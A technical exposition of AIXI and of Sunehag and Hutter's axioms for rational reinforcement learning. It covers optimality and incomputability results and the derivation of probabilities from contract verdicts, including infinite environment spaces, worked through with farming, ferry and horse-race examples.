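The parentheses after each operator show which variable it runs over. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- **Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))** adds up the weights of all programs q which, when U runs them on the actions a₁…aₘ, output exactly the percepts e₁…eₘ. The percepts before step k are those the agent has received, and the later ones are possible continuations. A program that contradicts the past contributes nothing, so the formula has conditioning built in. It does not divide by the probability of the history, because that number is the same for every action.
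- **[rₖ + … + rₘ]** is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's lifetime, at step m. Later versions usually replace the fixed lifetime with discounting.
- **Σ(eₘ)** averages over the last percept, and **max(aₘ)** picks the best last action for each history that could precede it. The formula repeats this pair for every earlier step.
- **argmax(aₖ)** returns the action that leads to the highest resulting value.

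The formula can use only deterministic programs without losing generality, because a program can contain a string of random bits and use them to imitate a random environment.

The order of the operators determines what the agent knows when it acts. In the earlier example, the farmer chooses the second action after seeing the weather and can expect 0.738. If both maximisations came before the averaging, the farmer would have to fix both actions in advance and could expect only 0.684. If the averaging came first, the farmer would know the weather before sowing and could expect 0.828.

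### An example with three programs

A grower has three years to live and works either a barley field or a vineyard each year. Barley always pays 0.4. Only three programs are available to describe the vineyard:

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Vineyard pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barren | 10 bits | 2⁻¹⁰ | 0 |
| Slow | 11 bits | 2⁻¹¹ | 0 the first year the grower works it, 1 in later years |
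| Fast | 11 bits | 2⁻¹¹ | 1 |

Only the ratios of the weights matter, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the grower starts with barley, the best possible total is 1.2. Starting with the vineyard is worth 1.45, as calculated below, so the grower works the vineyard. Suppose the grower receives nothing.

That percept rules out the fast program. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI's learning as elimination of this kind. The other two programs keep their weights, in the ratio 2 to 1, so the vineyard is barren with probability 2/3 and slow with probability 1/3. Two years remain:

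- Barley in both years pays 0.8.
- Barley followed by the vineyard pays 0.4 + 1/3 ≈ 0.733.
- The vineyard now pays 1 if it is slow, and the grower then works it again for another 1. If it pays 0 it is barren, and the grower returns to barley for 0.4. The expected total is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.933.

The grower therefore works the vineyard again, although barley has the higher expected reward for the coming year (0.4 against 0.333). The equation has no separate term for curiosity. Exploring is worthwhile here because the grower can choose the last action after seeing what the vineyard yields. The value of starting with the vineyard is therefore 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 0.933 = 1.45.

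The choice is sensitive to program length. A different universal machine could easily make the slow program one bit longer, at 12 bits. The odds after the first year would then be 4 to 1. Trying the vineyard again would be worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.72, and the grower would go back to barley.

### Optimality results

Hutter proved two general results about agents of this type before his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They hold for the best policy in a mixture over any countable class of environments, where each environment ν has a positive weight w(ν).

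The first is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average value, and the agent's policy already has the highest. The grower's policy earns 0.4 in the barren environment, 2 in the slow one and 3 in the fast one, while a policy of always working barley earns 1.2 in all three. Switching to barley would gain 0.8 in the barren environment but lose 0.8 in the slow one and 1.8 in the fast one. After weighting, the gain is 0.4 and the loss is 0.65. Leike later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property does not distinguish AIXI's policy from any other.

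The second result concerns learning. A policy is self-optimising for a class if, as the agent's lifetime grows, its average reward per step approaches the best achievable average in every environment of the class. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that if a class has any self-optimising policies, then the best policies for the mixture are self-optimising too.

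The proof compares shortfalls, where a policy's shortfall in an environment is the best achievable value there minus the policy's own value. Let μ be the true environment and π any rival policy. Of all policies, the mixture agent's has the smallest weighted sum of shortfalls, since it has the largest weighted sum of values. No shortfall is negative, so the single term for μ cannot exceed the whole sum. Therefore

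w(μ) · (agent's shortfall in μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · (π's shortfall in ν)

If π's average shortfall per step goes to zero in every environment, the right-hand side divided by the lifetime also goes to zero, and so does the agent's average shortfall in μ. The weight w(μ) affects only how quickly this happens. With a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the agent's shortfall could be about a million times the weighted sum of π's shortfalls.

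Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. For a lifetime of m steps, a simple self-optimising policy acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps (10,000 steps out of a million), estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the policy that is best under those estimates. Because such a policy exists, the theorem implies that the mixture agent is also self-optimising, even though it has no explicit rule for exploring.

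The result also has a version for discounted rewards, in which a single policy's value from the current history onwards approaches the optimum. For this application, the agent must look further ahead as time passes. Weighting the reward at step k by 1/k² achieves this, and the weighting is time consistent because each weight is tied to a fixed time step. Geometric discounting does not meet the requirement because its effective horizon never lengthens.

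The theorem gives AIXI no guarantee over its full class. Suppose the first action is irrevocable in two environments. In one, pressing the left button brings a reward of 1 at every later step, and pressing the right button brings no reward at any later step. In the other, the buttons are reversed. No policy does well in both, so no self-optimising policy exists for any class that contains both, including the class of all computable environments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *new intro textbook on aixi* describes the 2024 textbook's treatment of convergence as less optimistic than the 2005 book's, because the newer book takes account of Leike's work.

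### Incomputability

No computable predictor can match Solomonoff's error bound. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the essential argument in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can build a computable sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor's error on this sequence is at least 1/2 at every step.

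M can be approximated from below, but its predictions cannot. A prediction is a ratio of two values of M, and the estimates of both keep rising, so the estimated ratio can fall as well as rise. Sterkenburg gives a short proof by contradiction. If a program could approximate the predictions from below, we could compute a sequence by writing ones until the program confirms that the next bit is a 1 with probability above 1/2, then writing a 0 and starting again. The program would always confirm this eventually, because a sequence that ends in ones forever is computable and the predictor must learn it. The predictor would therefore be badly wrong infinitely often on a computable sequence, which the error bound rules out. Anyone who uses the approximations in practice must also decide when to stop computing. If they use a computable rule, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument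 applies to it.

AIXI has to compare expected values as well as predict. Leike proved that it is not limit computable, although *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes it that way. An agent is limit computable if a program can produce successive outputs that eventually settle on the agent's correct action, even if nothing signals that they have settled. For AIXI, the outputs may never settle when two actions have equal or almost equal values. Leike showed that an agent is limit computable if it can accept any action whose value is within some small ε of the best. Hutter also defined a computable variant, AIXItl, which is meant to outperform every agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per action. AIXItl needs about t · 2^l steps per action.

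### The assumption of expected reward

None of this work derives the rule that an agent should maximise expected reward. Hutter calls it "natural" to define the best agent as the one with the highest total reward, and when the environment is uncertain he replaces the total with its expectation. The theorems then describe what such an agent achieves.

An agent can accept Solomonoff's weights and still choose by another rule. A grower who maximised the worst-case total would choose barley every year and be sure of 1.2. That policy is also Pareto optimal, because any policy that tries the vineyard earns less than 1.2 in the barren environment. Hutter's optimality theorems therefore give no reason to call this grower irrational. They also give no reason for an agent to have probabilistic beliefs. Sunehag and Hutter's *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) drops both assumptions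 and instead requires the agent to be consistent in the contracts it accepts and rejects.

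## The 2011 axioms: from accepting contracts to having beliefs

Sunehag and Hutter's *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* takes rewards as given and derives only probabilities, so its axioms and proof are much shorter than Savage's. It begins with an agent that cannot affect what happens and then extends the theory to one that can.

### Contracts and verdicts

An agent is about to see one of m possible outcomes. A contract is a list of m numbers x = (x₁, …, xₘ). If the agent accepts it and outcome k occurs, the agent receives xₖ, or pays if xₖ is negative. If the agent rejects it, nothing changes hands. The agent's verdict on each contract is "accept", "reject" or "either", and Z is the set of contracts that it finds acceptable, including those where either verdict would do. Sunehag and Hutter call the agent rational if it satisfies four axioms:

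- **Completeness:** every contract is acceptable, rejectable or both.
- **Symmetry:** x is acceptable if and only if −x is rejectable.
- **Combination:** if x and y are acceptable, so is λx + γy for all non-negative numbers λ and γ.
- **Sure results:** a contract with no negative payoffs is acceptable, and a contract with only negative payoffs is not.

The contract −x reverses the gains and losses of x. The axioms also cover choices between two contracts, because the agent prefers x to y if it would accept x − y, the contract that gives up y in exchange for x. The combination axiom makes these preferences transitive, since (x − y) + (y − z) = x − z.

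### The picture for two outcomes

Suppose the outcomes are rain and no rain. Each contract is a point in a plane, with the payoff for rain on the horizontal axis and the payoff for no rain on the vertical axis. The agent accepts everything in the upper right quadrant, where it cannot lose, and nothing inside the lower left quadrant, where it always loses. Contracts inside the other two quadrants are gambles, because the agent gains under one outcome and loses under the other.

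By the combination axiom, if the agent accepts a contract, it accepts every contract on the ray from the origin through that point. In the lower right quadrant, the agent wins if it rains and loses if it does not. As a ray from the origin turns clockwise through this quadrant, the possible loss starts small compared with the gain and grows, and at some angle the agent stops accepting. If this happens at the ray through (3, −7), then by symmetry the agent's verdicts in the upper left quadrant change at the opposite ray, through (−3, 7). The two rays form one straight line through the origin, with the acceptable contracts on the upper right side.

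The vector (7, 3) is perpendicular to this line and points towards the acceptable side. Dividing it by 10, so that its entries sum to 1, gives (0.7, 0.3), the agent's probabilities for rain and no rain. Under these probabilities, the contract (3, −7) has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0.

### The hyperplane theorem

With more outcomes, the line becomes a plane or, in general, a hyperplane. Write p·x for the sum p₁x₁ + … + pₘxₘ. Sunehag and Hutter's theorem states that for every rational agent there is exactly one list of non-negative numbers p₁, …, pₘ with sum 1 such that

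{x : p·x > 0} ⊆ Z ⊆ {x : p·x ≥ 0}

In other words, the agent accepts every contract with positive expected value under p and no contract with negative expected value. The proof has five steps.

1. **The acceptable contracts form a convex cone.** By the combination axiom, Z contains all sums and non-negative multiples of its members. By symmetry, the rejectable contracts are the mirror image −Z, which is also a convex cone. By completeness, Z and −Z together contain every contract.
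2. **The interiors of Z and −Z do not overlap.** A point is in the interior of a set if the set also contains a small ball around it. Suppose x were in both interiors. Then −x would also be in the interior of Z. Adding −x to every contract in the ball around x would give a ball of acceptable contracts around the origin. Every contract is a multiple of one in that ball, so the agent would have to accept everything, including a contract that loses 1 whatever happens.
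3. **A hyperplane through the origin separates them.** The interiors are not empty, because Z contains every contract with only positive payoffs. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, a hyperplane can separate any two open convex sets that do not overlap. This one passes through the origin because both cones come arbitrarily close to it. So there is a vector p, not zero, with p·x ≥ 0 for every x in Z and p·x ≤ 0 for every x in −Z.
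4. **The agent accepts everything strictly on the positive side.** If p·x > 0, then x is not in −Z. By completeness it must be in Z.
5. **The vector gives probabilities.** A contract that pays 1 for outcome k and 0 otherwise cannot lose, so the agent accepts it, and therefore pₖ ≥ 0. Dividing p by the sum of its entries makes them sum to 1. No other probability vector would do, because it would give some contract a positive expected value where p gives a negative one.

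The axioms leave some freedom on the hyperplane itself, where the expected value is exactly zero. An agent that accepts every contract with p·x ≥ 0 satisfies all four axioms, and if its probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the contract (3, −7) is both acceptable and rejectable to it. So the remark in Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 paper that only the zero contract can be both does not follow from the axioms.

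### Narrowing down the probabilities

A trader's goods are due on a ferry that may be on time, late or cancelled. Four verdicts already say a good deal about the trader's beliefs:

| Payoffs (on time, late, cancelled) | Verdict | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1) | accept | p(on time) ≥ 0.5 |
| (2, −3, −3) | reject | p(on time) ≤ 0.6 |
| (0, 1, −3) | accept | p(late) ≥ 3 × p(cancelled) |
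| (0, 1, −4) | reject | p(late) ≤ 4 × p(cancelled) |

Together they put the probability of a late ferry between 0.3 and 0.4 and that of a cancellation between 0.08 and 0.125.

These verdicts also commit the trader to others. Twice the first contract plus the third gives (2, −1, −5). Adding the harmless contract (0, 0, 2) gives (2, −1, −3), so the trader must accept this contract too. Accepting (−3, 1, 1) would be a mistake, because adding twice the first contract to it gives a loss of 1 in every case.

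Other contracts remain open, such as (1, −1, −2), whose expected value could be anything from −0.125 to 0.12. Quaeghebeur, de Cooman and Hermans (2012), in *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models*, call such a contract unresolved. Their theory extends a list of verdicts by accepting all combinations of accepted contracts and rejecting whatever would conflict with the list, and lets the agent leave the rest undecided. Sunehag and Hutter's agent has to decide every case, and only this complete set of verdicts narrows the range of probabilities to a single point.

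### Marginals, conditioning and Bayes' rule

Sunehag and Hutter obtain the usual operations on probabilities by looking at the agent's verdicts on particular kinds of contract. Their example is a pair of horse races. Suppose Ash or Birch will win the first race and Comet or Dart the second, and that the agent's verdicts on contracts about both races correspond to these probabilities:

| | Comet wins | Dart wins |
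|---|---|---|
| **Ash wins** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Birch wins** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose a bookmaker offers contracts whose payoffs depend only on the first race. The agent can already judge these, because they are a subset of the contracts on both races. A contract that pays a if Ash wins and b if Birch wins has an expected value of (0.3 + 0.2)a + (0.1 + 0.4)b. The agent's probabilities for the first race are therefore 0.5 for Ash and 0.5 for Birch. These row totals are called marginal probabilities.

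Conditional probabilities come from contracts that are void unless a particular horse wins the first race. If a contract pays c for Comet and d for Dart, but only if Ash has won, its expected value is 0.3c + 0.2d. Dividing this by 0.5, the probability that Ash wins, doesn't change its sign, so the agent makes the same decisions as one that gives Comet a probability of 0.6 and Dart 0.4, which are the conditional probabilities given that Ash wins. Bayes' rule follows because the probability that Ash and Comet both win, 0.3, is both 0.5 × 0.6, starting from Ash, and 0.4 × 0.75, starting from Comet.

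The division fails if the agent gives Ash no chance of winning. Every contract that is void unless Ash wins then has an expected value of zero, and the axioms allow the agent to accept one that is certain to lose if Ash does win. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, avoid this with slightly different axioms, under which the agent must refuse any contract that can lose and cannot gain. The agent then expresses its beliefs about what follows an event of probability zero by which contracts of zero expected value it accepts. This matters for continuous quantities, because someone may give every exact height probability zero and still have definite beliefs about the weight of a person who is exactly 1.8 metres tall.

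So far, the agent has given all its verdicts before the first race. Sunehag and Hutter define learning as keeping to those verdicts afterwards, but their four axioms do not require this. Suppose Ash wins and the agent then gives Comet a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.6. Its verdicts before the race satisfy the axioms, and so do its verdicts after it, but the agent can lose by acting on both. Before the race it would accept a contract that gains 0.41 if Ash and Comet win, loses 0.59 if Ash and Dart win, and is void otherwise. After Ash's win it would accept another that loses 0.69 if Comet wins and gains 0.31 if Dart wins. Together, the two contracts then lose 0.28 whichever horse wins the second race.

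In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter derive conditioning from a separate principle of time consistency. Suppose an agent's best prediction for the next few bits of a sequence begins with a 1, and the next bit is a 1. The principle requires the rest of that prediction to still be the agent's best for the remaining bits, whatever the rewards for different kinds of error. The agent must then keep the relative probabilities of all sequences consistent with the new bit, which is the same as conditioning on it.

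### Actions that affect the outcome

Suppose the agent chooses between action 1, with payoffs x, and action 2, with payoffs y, and the action can influence the outcome. Sunehag and Hutter replace the reactive environment with two passive ones, one for each action. An outcome is now a pair (i, j), where action 1 would lead to i and action 2 would lead to j. By definition, the agent prefers action 1 if it accepts the contract that pays xᵢ − yⱼ for the pair (i, j).

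The hyperplane theorem applies to contracts on pairs and gives a joint probability rᵢⱼ for each pair. The expected value of the contract splits into two parts:

Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ(xᵢ − yⱼ) = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼyⱼ, where pᵢ = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ and qⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ

The agent therefore chooses action 1 if Σ pᵢxᵢ is greater than Σ qⱼyⱼ, and action 2 if it is smaller. Here pᵢ are the agent's probabilities given action 1, and qⱼ are those given action 2. Both lists are marginals of a single joint distribution, so each sums to 1.

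In the earlier example of the blighted crop, the contract for spraying rather than not spraying has these payoffs, after the cost of 0.1 for spraying:

| With spraying | Without spraying | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| blight | blight | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 |
| blight | healthy | 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 |
| healthy | blight | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| healthy | healthy | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 |

With the earlier probabilities (0.1, 0, 0.4 and 0.5, in row order), the contract is worth 0.22. This is the difference between the two actions' expected values, so the farmer sprays. The faulty argument against spraying is based only on the first and last rows.

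Sunehag and Hutter's own proof compares action 1 with a zero contract on action 2 to find p, then reverses the roles to find q. Each comparison determines a list of probabilities only up to a positive factor, so the two together do not determine how to weigh one action against the other. Doubling every payoff from action 1 would not change an agent's choices in either comparison, but the agent would then choose a certain 1 from action 1 over a certain 1.5 from action 2. The definition in terms of pairs rules this out, because the corresponding contract pays −0.5 for every pair.

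The theorem uses verdicts on all contracts about pairs, including those that nobody could settle, such as one that pays only if spraying would have saved the crop. The result doesn't need those contracts. Contracts of the form xᵢ − yⱼ are closed under addition and scaling and include the contract that pays 1 for certain, so the proof works for them alone. It then gives p and q without fixing the joint distribution.

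Most of the assumptions are in the definition of preference. It implies that only the differences between payoffs matter, so the agent cannot like or dislike an action for its own sake unless the payoffs include this. The combination axiom must also hold across actions. If the agent prefers action 1 with x to action 2 with y, and action 1 with x′ to action 2 with y′, it must not prefer action 2 with y + y′ to action 1 with x + x′. Sunehag and Hutter prove that an agent with such preferences acts on one probability distribution for each action. The proof does not settle whether these distributions describe what an action would cause or what it would be evidence for.

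In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008), the economist Edi Karni derives action-dependent probabilities from a richer set of choices. He considers preferences over plans that specify an action and a bet for each piece of information the agent might receive. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule, these preferences determine a unique prior and a set of posterior probabilities that depend on the action. Karni also derives utilities.

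### From one choice to many

To extend the result to T decisions, Sunehag and Hutter treat the choice of a policy as a single action. The outcome is the whole sequence of percepts, and the payoff is the total reward. In the 2015 version, they list every possible complete history and give it a probability under each policy. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Comparing policies two at a time could give the same policy different probabilities in different comparisons. To prevent this, an outcome has to specify what every policy would lead to. For the farmer with a sack of grain, who had eight policies, an outcome would be a list of eight histories.

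The 2011 paper expresses the agent's beliefs as the probabilities of future percepts given the history and a sequence of future actions, Pr(jₜ, …, j_T | a₁, j₁, …, aₜ₋₁, jₜ₋₁, aₜ, …, a_T), where j stands for percepts. The argument gives only a separate distribution for each policy, which is weaker. Suppose the farmer compares two policies that both sow the grain and harvest after rain, but differ in what they do after a drought. The axioms allow him to give rain a probability of 0.7 under the first policy and 0.3 under the second. This cannot happen in an environment as defined at the start, because the weather can depend only on the history so far and the current action, which are the same under both policies.

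The difficulty disappears if the outcomes are complete deterministic environments, like the states that make a policy an act in Savage's sense. Both policies then face the same weather in the first season in every outcome. Sunehag and Hutter take this approach in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, where a policy is a contract that gives a specific total reward in each environment. The agent needs only one probability for each environment, and these probabilities determine those of percepts under every policy.

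### Linear payoffs

The combination axiom fails for many sensible people if the payoffs are in money. Someone might value each pound of gain fully up to £100 and each further pound at a quarter as much. They would accept a coin toss that wins £100 or loses £60, since 100 is more than 60. The axiom then requires them to accept the same toss at three times the stakes, but they would refuse, because a gain of £300 is worth only 150 to them, which is less than the £180 they could lose.

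Quaeghebeur and colleagues therefore derive scaling and addition from the assumption that payoffs are in units of utility, where twice the number is always worth twice as much, rather than treating them as requirements of rationality in general. Miranda and Zaffalon (2022), in *Nonlinear desirability theory*, show how to replace the axiom for money. The agent converts each payoff to its utility, adds the utilities, and converts the total back into money. For the coin toss, tripling the utilities gives a gain of 300 and a loss of 180, which correspond to winning £900 or losing £180. The person above would accept that contract. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) also relaxes the assumption of linear utility while keeping the core rationality requirements.

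In reinforcement learning, an agent's aim is by definition to maximise a sum of rewards, so a reward of 2 is worth exactly two rewards of 1. Sunehag and Hutter's axiom suits that setting, but it gives no reason to think that anything an agent cares about, such as money or food, comes in units whose values add up in this way.

### A verdict on every contract

Completeness is the most criticized requirement. Zaffalon and Miranda point out that even von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that a person can always compare two options. In 2015, Sunehag and Hutter replied that completeness describes the setting and is hardly an assumption, since an agent that receives an offer has to accept or reject it.

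This reply is right about the completeness axiom, but it does not justify symmetry. Being forced to answer does not explain why an agent that finds one side of a contract rejectable must find the other acceptable. A cautious trader could reject every contract that the four verdicts about the ferry leave open. The trader would then have a verdict on every contract and never accept a combination that is sure to lose, but would break symmetry by rejecting both (1, −1, −2) and its other side, (−1, 1, 2). Buchak's risk-weighted agent also breaks symmetry. If it squares probabilities, it values a coin toss that wins 2 or loses 1 at −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, and the other side at −2 + 0.25 × 3 = −1.25, so it rejects both.

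If the two axioms don't both hold, the acceptable contracts still form a convex cone, but the cone may be narrower than a half-space. Many hyperplanes then have the whole cone on one side, and each corresponds to a different probability vector. Zaffalon and Miranda describe how such a cone determines a closed convex set of probability distributions. The cautious trader would pay at most 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if the ferry is on time, and sell one for no less than 0.6. If the highest buying price equals the lowest selling price for every contract, only one distribution remains, as in de Finetti's theory. At the other extreme, *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) identifies the smallest coherent set of acceptable contracts, which contains only contracts on which the agent cannot lose. An agent with this set has no opinion about which outcome is more likely.

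An agent with a single task may not need precise probabilities. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, a customer chooses between two companies that sell equally good pizzas at the same price. The customer only needs to believe that one company is more likely to deliver on time, and any probabilities that put that company ahead lead to the same choice. If its pizzas cost more, the customer also has to judge whether the difference in punctuality is worth the extra money, and each new price narrows the range of probabilities that fit the customer's choices. The theorem requires the agent to be ready for every possible task.

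A more recent result replaces coherence over all contracts with competence at many tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents in a finite environment where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and where every state is reachable from every other. A task is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Suppose that on all tasks of up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone who can observe which actions it chooses for different tasks can estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

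√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.075. The method offers the agent two ways to succeed. If it begins with one action, it must then see the transition at most k times in a fixed number of attempts. If it begins with another, it must see the transition more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches between these actions shows roughly how many times to expect the transition. Similarly, a contract reveals a probability through the payoff at which the agent changes its verdict. The proof needs only about n such tasks, far fewer than all possible ones. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partially observable environments, and to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half.

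Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at every task that concerns only the next state while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Their main theorem concerns the true probabilities, because it assumes that the agent succeeds. Sunehag and Hutter assume only that the agent's verdicts are consistent, so the beliefs they derive may be wrong. For example, a trader who is sure that the ferry will be on time can satisfy all four axioms and lose money every week.

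## Infinitely many environments: how the axioms lead to AIXI

The hyperplane theorem covers contracts with finitely many payoffs, which is enough for an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. For example, with two actions and two possible percepts, there are 2⁶² deterministic environments for five steps. But AIXI's mixture includes every environment that a program can generate, and there are infinitely many of these. Programs are finite strings, so we can number the environments by listing their programs in order of length. A contract on the environments is then an infinite list x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), where xₖ is the payoff if environment k is the true one. Sunehag and Hutter extend their theorem to such lists and derive the general form of AIXI from it.

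### Spaces of contracts

An infinite contract may have no finite expected value. If environment k has probability 2⁻ᵏ and the contract pays 2ᵏ there, every environment adds 1 to the sum, which grows without limit. Sunehag and Hutter therefore restrict the contracts that the agent must judge. They give each contract a size, called its norm, and admit only contracts of finite size. Two spaces matter most, and in both the size is the upper limit of the payoffs, ignoring their signs:

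- **ℓ∞** contains all bounded contracts, such as (1, 1, 1, …).
- **c₀** contains only contracts whose payoffs tend to zero, such as (1, 1/2, 1/3, …).

A weighted space multiplies payoff k by a positive number before measuring a contract's size. If that number is 1/k, the weighted version of c₀ contains every contract for which xₖ/k tends to zero, including contracts whose payoffs grow like √k.

The four axioms are the same as in the finite case, now applied to every contract in the space. The theorem then states that there is a positive continuous linear functional f with

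{x : f(x) > 0} ⊆ Z ⊆ {x : f(x) ≥ 0}

where Z is again the set of acceptable contracts. A linear functional gives each contract a number, and gives a combination of contracts the same combination of their numbers. It is continuous if small changes to a contract make only small changes to its number, and positive if contracts without losses never get a negative one. The continuous linear functionals on a space make up its dual space.

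With finitely many outcomes, every linear functional has the form p₁x₁ + … + pₘxₘ, so the hyperplane always yields a list of probabilities. With infinitely many, the result depends on the space:

| Space of contracts | Form of f | Agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| c₀ | Σ pₖxₖ, where Σ pₖ is finite | countably additive |
| ℓ∞ | may include a part that no list of pₖ expresses | perhaps only finitely additive |
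| c₀ weighted by 1/k | Σ pₖxₖ, where Σ k·pₖ is finite | countably additive, with little probability on late environments |

To see why, let x⁽ʲ⁾ be the contract x with every payoff after the jth replaced by 0. In c₀, the discarded payoffs are all close to 0 when j is large, so f(x⁽ʲ⁾) approaches f(x) by continuity. The values of finite contracts therefore determine the value of every contract. In ℓ∞, cutting off (1, 1, 1, …) discards payoffs of 1 however large j is, so continuity doesn't determine its value from the values of finite contracts.

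Although the third space is larger than ℓ∞, countable additivity holds again, but only with a restriction on the agent's probabilities. They can be proportional to 2⁻ᵏ, since Σ k·2⁻ᵏ = 2, but not to 1/k², because some contracts in the space would then have an infinite expected value.

### Banach limits

The lamp from the earlier example will light up on some future day, and a contract pays xₖ if that happens on day k. An agent that values contracts at the long-run average of the xₖ would pay 1 for a ticket that pays 1 whatever the day, 1/2 for one that pays 1 only on even days, and nothing for one that pays 1 only within the first million days. It therefore gives each individual day probability zero, even though it gives all the days together probability 1.

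Some bounded contracts have no long-run average, for example when the payoffs alternate between runs of zeros and runs of ones, with each run twice as long as the last. Another form of the Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that the agent's rule extends to all bounded contracts as a continuous linear functional. Such an extension is a Banach limit. If a contract's payoffs converge, every Banach limit assigns it their ordinary limit. If they don't converge, different Banach limits can assign it different values.

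Sunehag and Hutter give the example of an agent that accepts any contract whose Banach limit is at least zero. This agent breaks their fourth axiom, which forbids accepting a sure loss. The contract (−1, −1/2, −1/3, …) loses in every case, but its Banach limit is zero, so the agent accepts it. Sunehag and Hutter reprinted the example unchanged in 2015.

A tie-breaking rule fixes this. When the Banach limit is zero, the agent accepts x only if Σ 2⁻ᵏxₖ is at least zero. The sum is positive for (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) and negative for its reverse, so the agent now accepts the first and rejects the second. The rule also preserves the other three axioms. The functional f is still the Banach limit, so an agent can satisfy all four axioms on ℓ∞ and still assign probability zero to each individual outcome.

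### Monotone decision makers

To exclude such agents, Sunehag and Hutter require the decision maker to be monotone, meaning that for every bounded contract x, it makes the same decision on x⁽ʲ⁾ as on x for all sufficiently large j. The repaired agent is not monotone. It accepts (−2, 1, 1, 1, …), which has a Banach limit of 1, but rejects every cut-off version, which has a limit of zero and a negative tie-breaking sum. Sunehag and Hutter prove that a monotone rational agent on ℓ∞ maximises an ordinary sum Σ pₖxₖ. The condition has the same purpose as Arrow's monotone continuity in Savage's theory.

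As printed, the definition of monotonicity excludes too many agents. Take an agent with probabilities 2⁻ᵏ and the contract (1, −3, 3, −3, 3, …), whose expected value is exactly zero. If we cut the contract off after one, two, three and four payoffs, the expected values are 1/2, −1/4, 1/8 and −1/16. The agent accepts every version with an odd number of payoffs and rejects every version with an even number, so its decision keeps alternating as payoffs are added. A similar contract exists for every agent that gives positive probability to infinitely many environments, so the definition excludes all such agents, including AIXI. The only monotone agents are those that give zero probability to all but finitely many environments.

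Sunehag and Hutter's preceding proposition contains a better condition, that f(x⁽ʲ⁾) approaches f(x) for every bounded contract x. This means that the agent's fair price for the cut-off contract must approach its fair price for the whole contract. The agent with probabilities 2⁻ᵏ meets this condition, because its prices in the example shrink to zero. The agent with the Banach limit does not, because it would pay 1 for the ticket (1, 1, 1, …) and nothing for any cut-off version. On ℓ∞ the condition is equivalent to countable additivity, so it gives the result that Sunehag and Hutter wanted from monotonicity.

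### A gap in the separation proof

The proof of the infinite theorem repeats the finite one, separating the interiors of Z and −Z with a hyperplane. This requires Z to have a nonempty interior. In ℓ∞ it does, because every contract within 1/2 of (1, 1, 1, …) has only positive payoffs and is therefore acceptable. This argument fails in c₀, where every contract's payoffs tend to zero, so an arbitrarily small change can turn one of them into a loss.

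The theorem can in fact fail on c₀. The counterexample uses a non-principal ultrafilter, which classifies every set of whole numbers as large or small. Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large. Two large sets always overlap in a large set, any set that contains a large set is large, and every finite set is small. Let an agent accept a contract in c₀ if the set of environments where it does not lose is large. All four axioms hold:

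- **Completeness and symmetry:** every environment belongs to the set where x does not lose or to the set where −x does not lose, so at least one of these sets is large. The agent rejects x exactly when it would accept −x.
- **Combination:** if x and y each avoid a loss on a large set, both avoid one on the overlap, which is large, and so does any combination of them.
- **Sure results:** a contract that never loses avoids a loss on the set of all environments, which is large. A contract that always loses avoids one only on the empty set, which is small.

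The agent accepts the contract that pays 1 in environment k and 0 elsewhere. It also accepts the reverse contract, which loses in only one environment. If f represents the agent, it must be at least zero on both contracts, so pₖ = 0. This holds for every k, so f is zero everywhere and cannot represent the agent.

The theorem holds if we add a closure axiom, under which an agent that accepts every contract in a sequence converging to x also accepts x. The ultrafilter agent violates this axiom. It accepts every cut-off version of (−1, −1/2, −1/3, …), because each loses in only finitely many environments, but it does not accept their limit, the whole contract. With the axiom, the contracts that the agent does not accept form an open set. This set is not empty, because it contains the sure losses, and by completeness the agent rejects everything in it. The set of rejectable contracts therefore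 has a nonempty interior, so its mirror image Z does too, and the rest of the proof works.

The gap affects only very strange agents. Proving that a non-principal ultrafilter exists requires the axiom of choice, and nobody can specify one explicitly. If Z is a Borel set, meaning it can be built from open sets in countably many set operations, the Baire category theorem implies that Z has an interior, and the original theorem holds. A similar problem occurs with utilities. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* uses the axiom of choice to show that an agent can obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms even though its preferences over finite lotteries don't determine its preferences over infinite ones.

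### Policies as contracts

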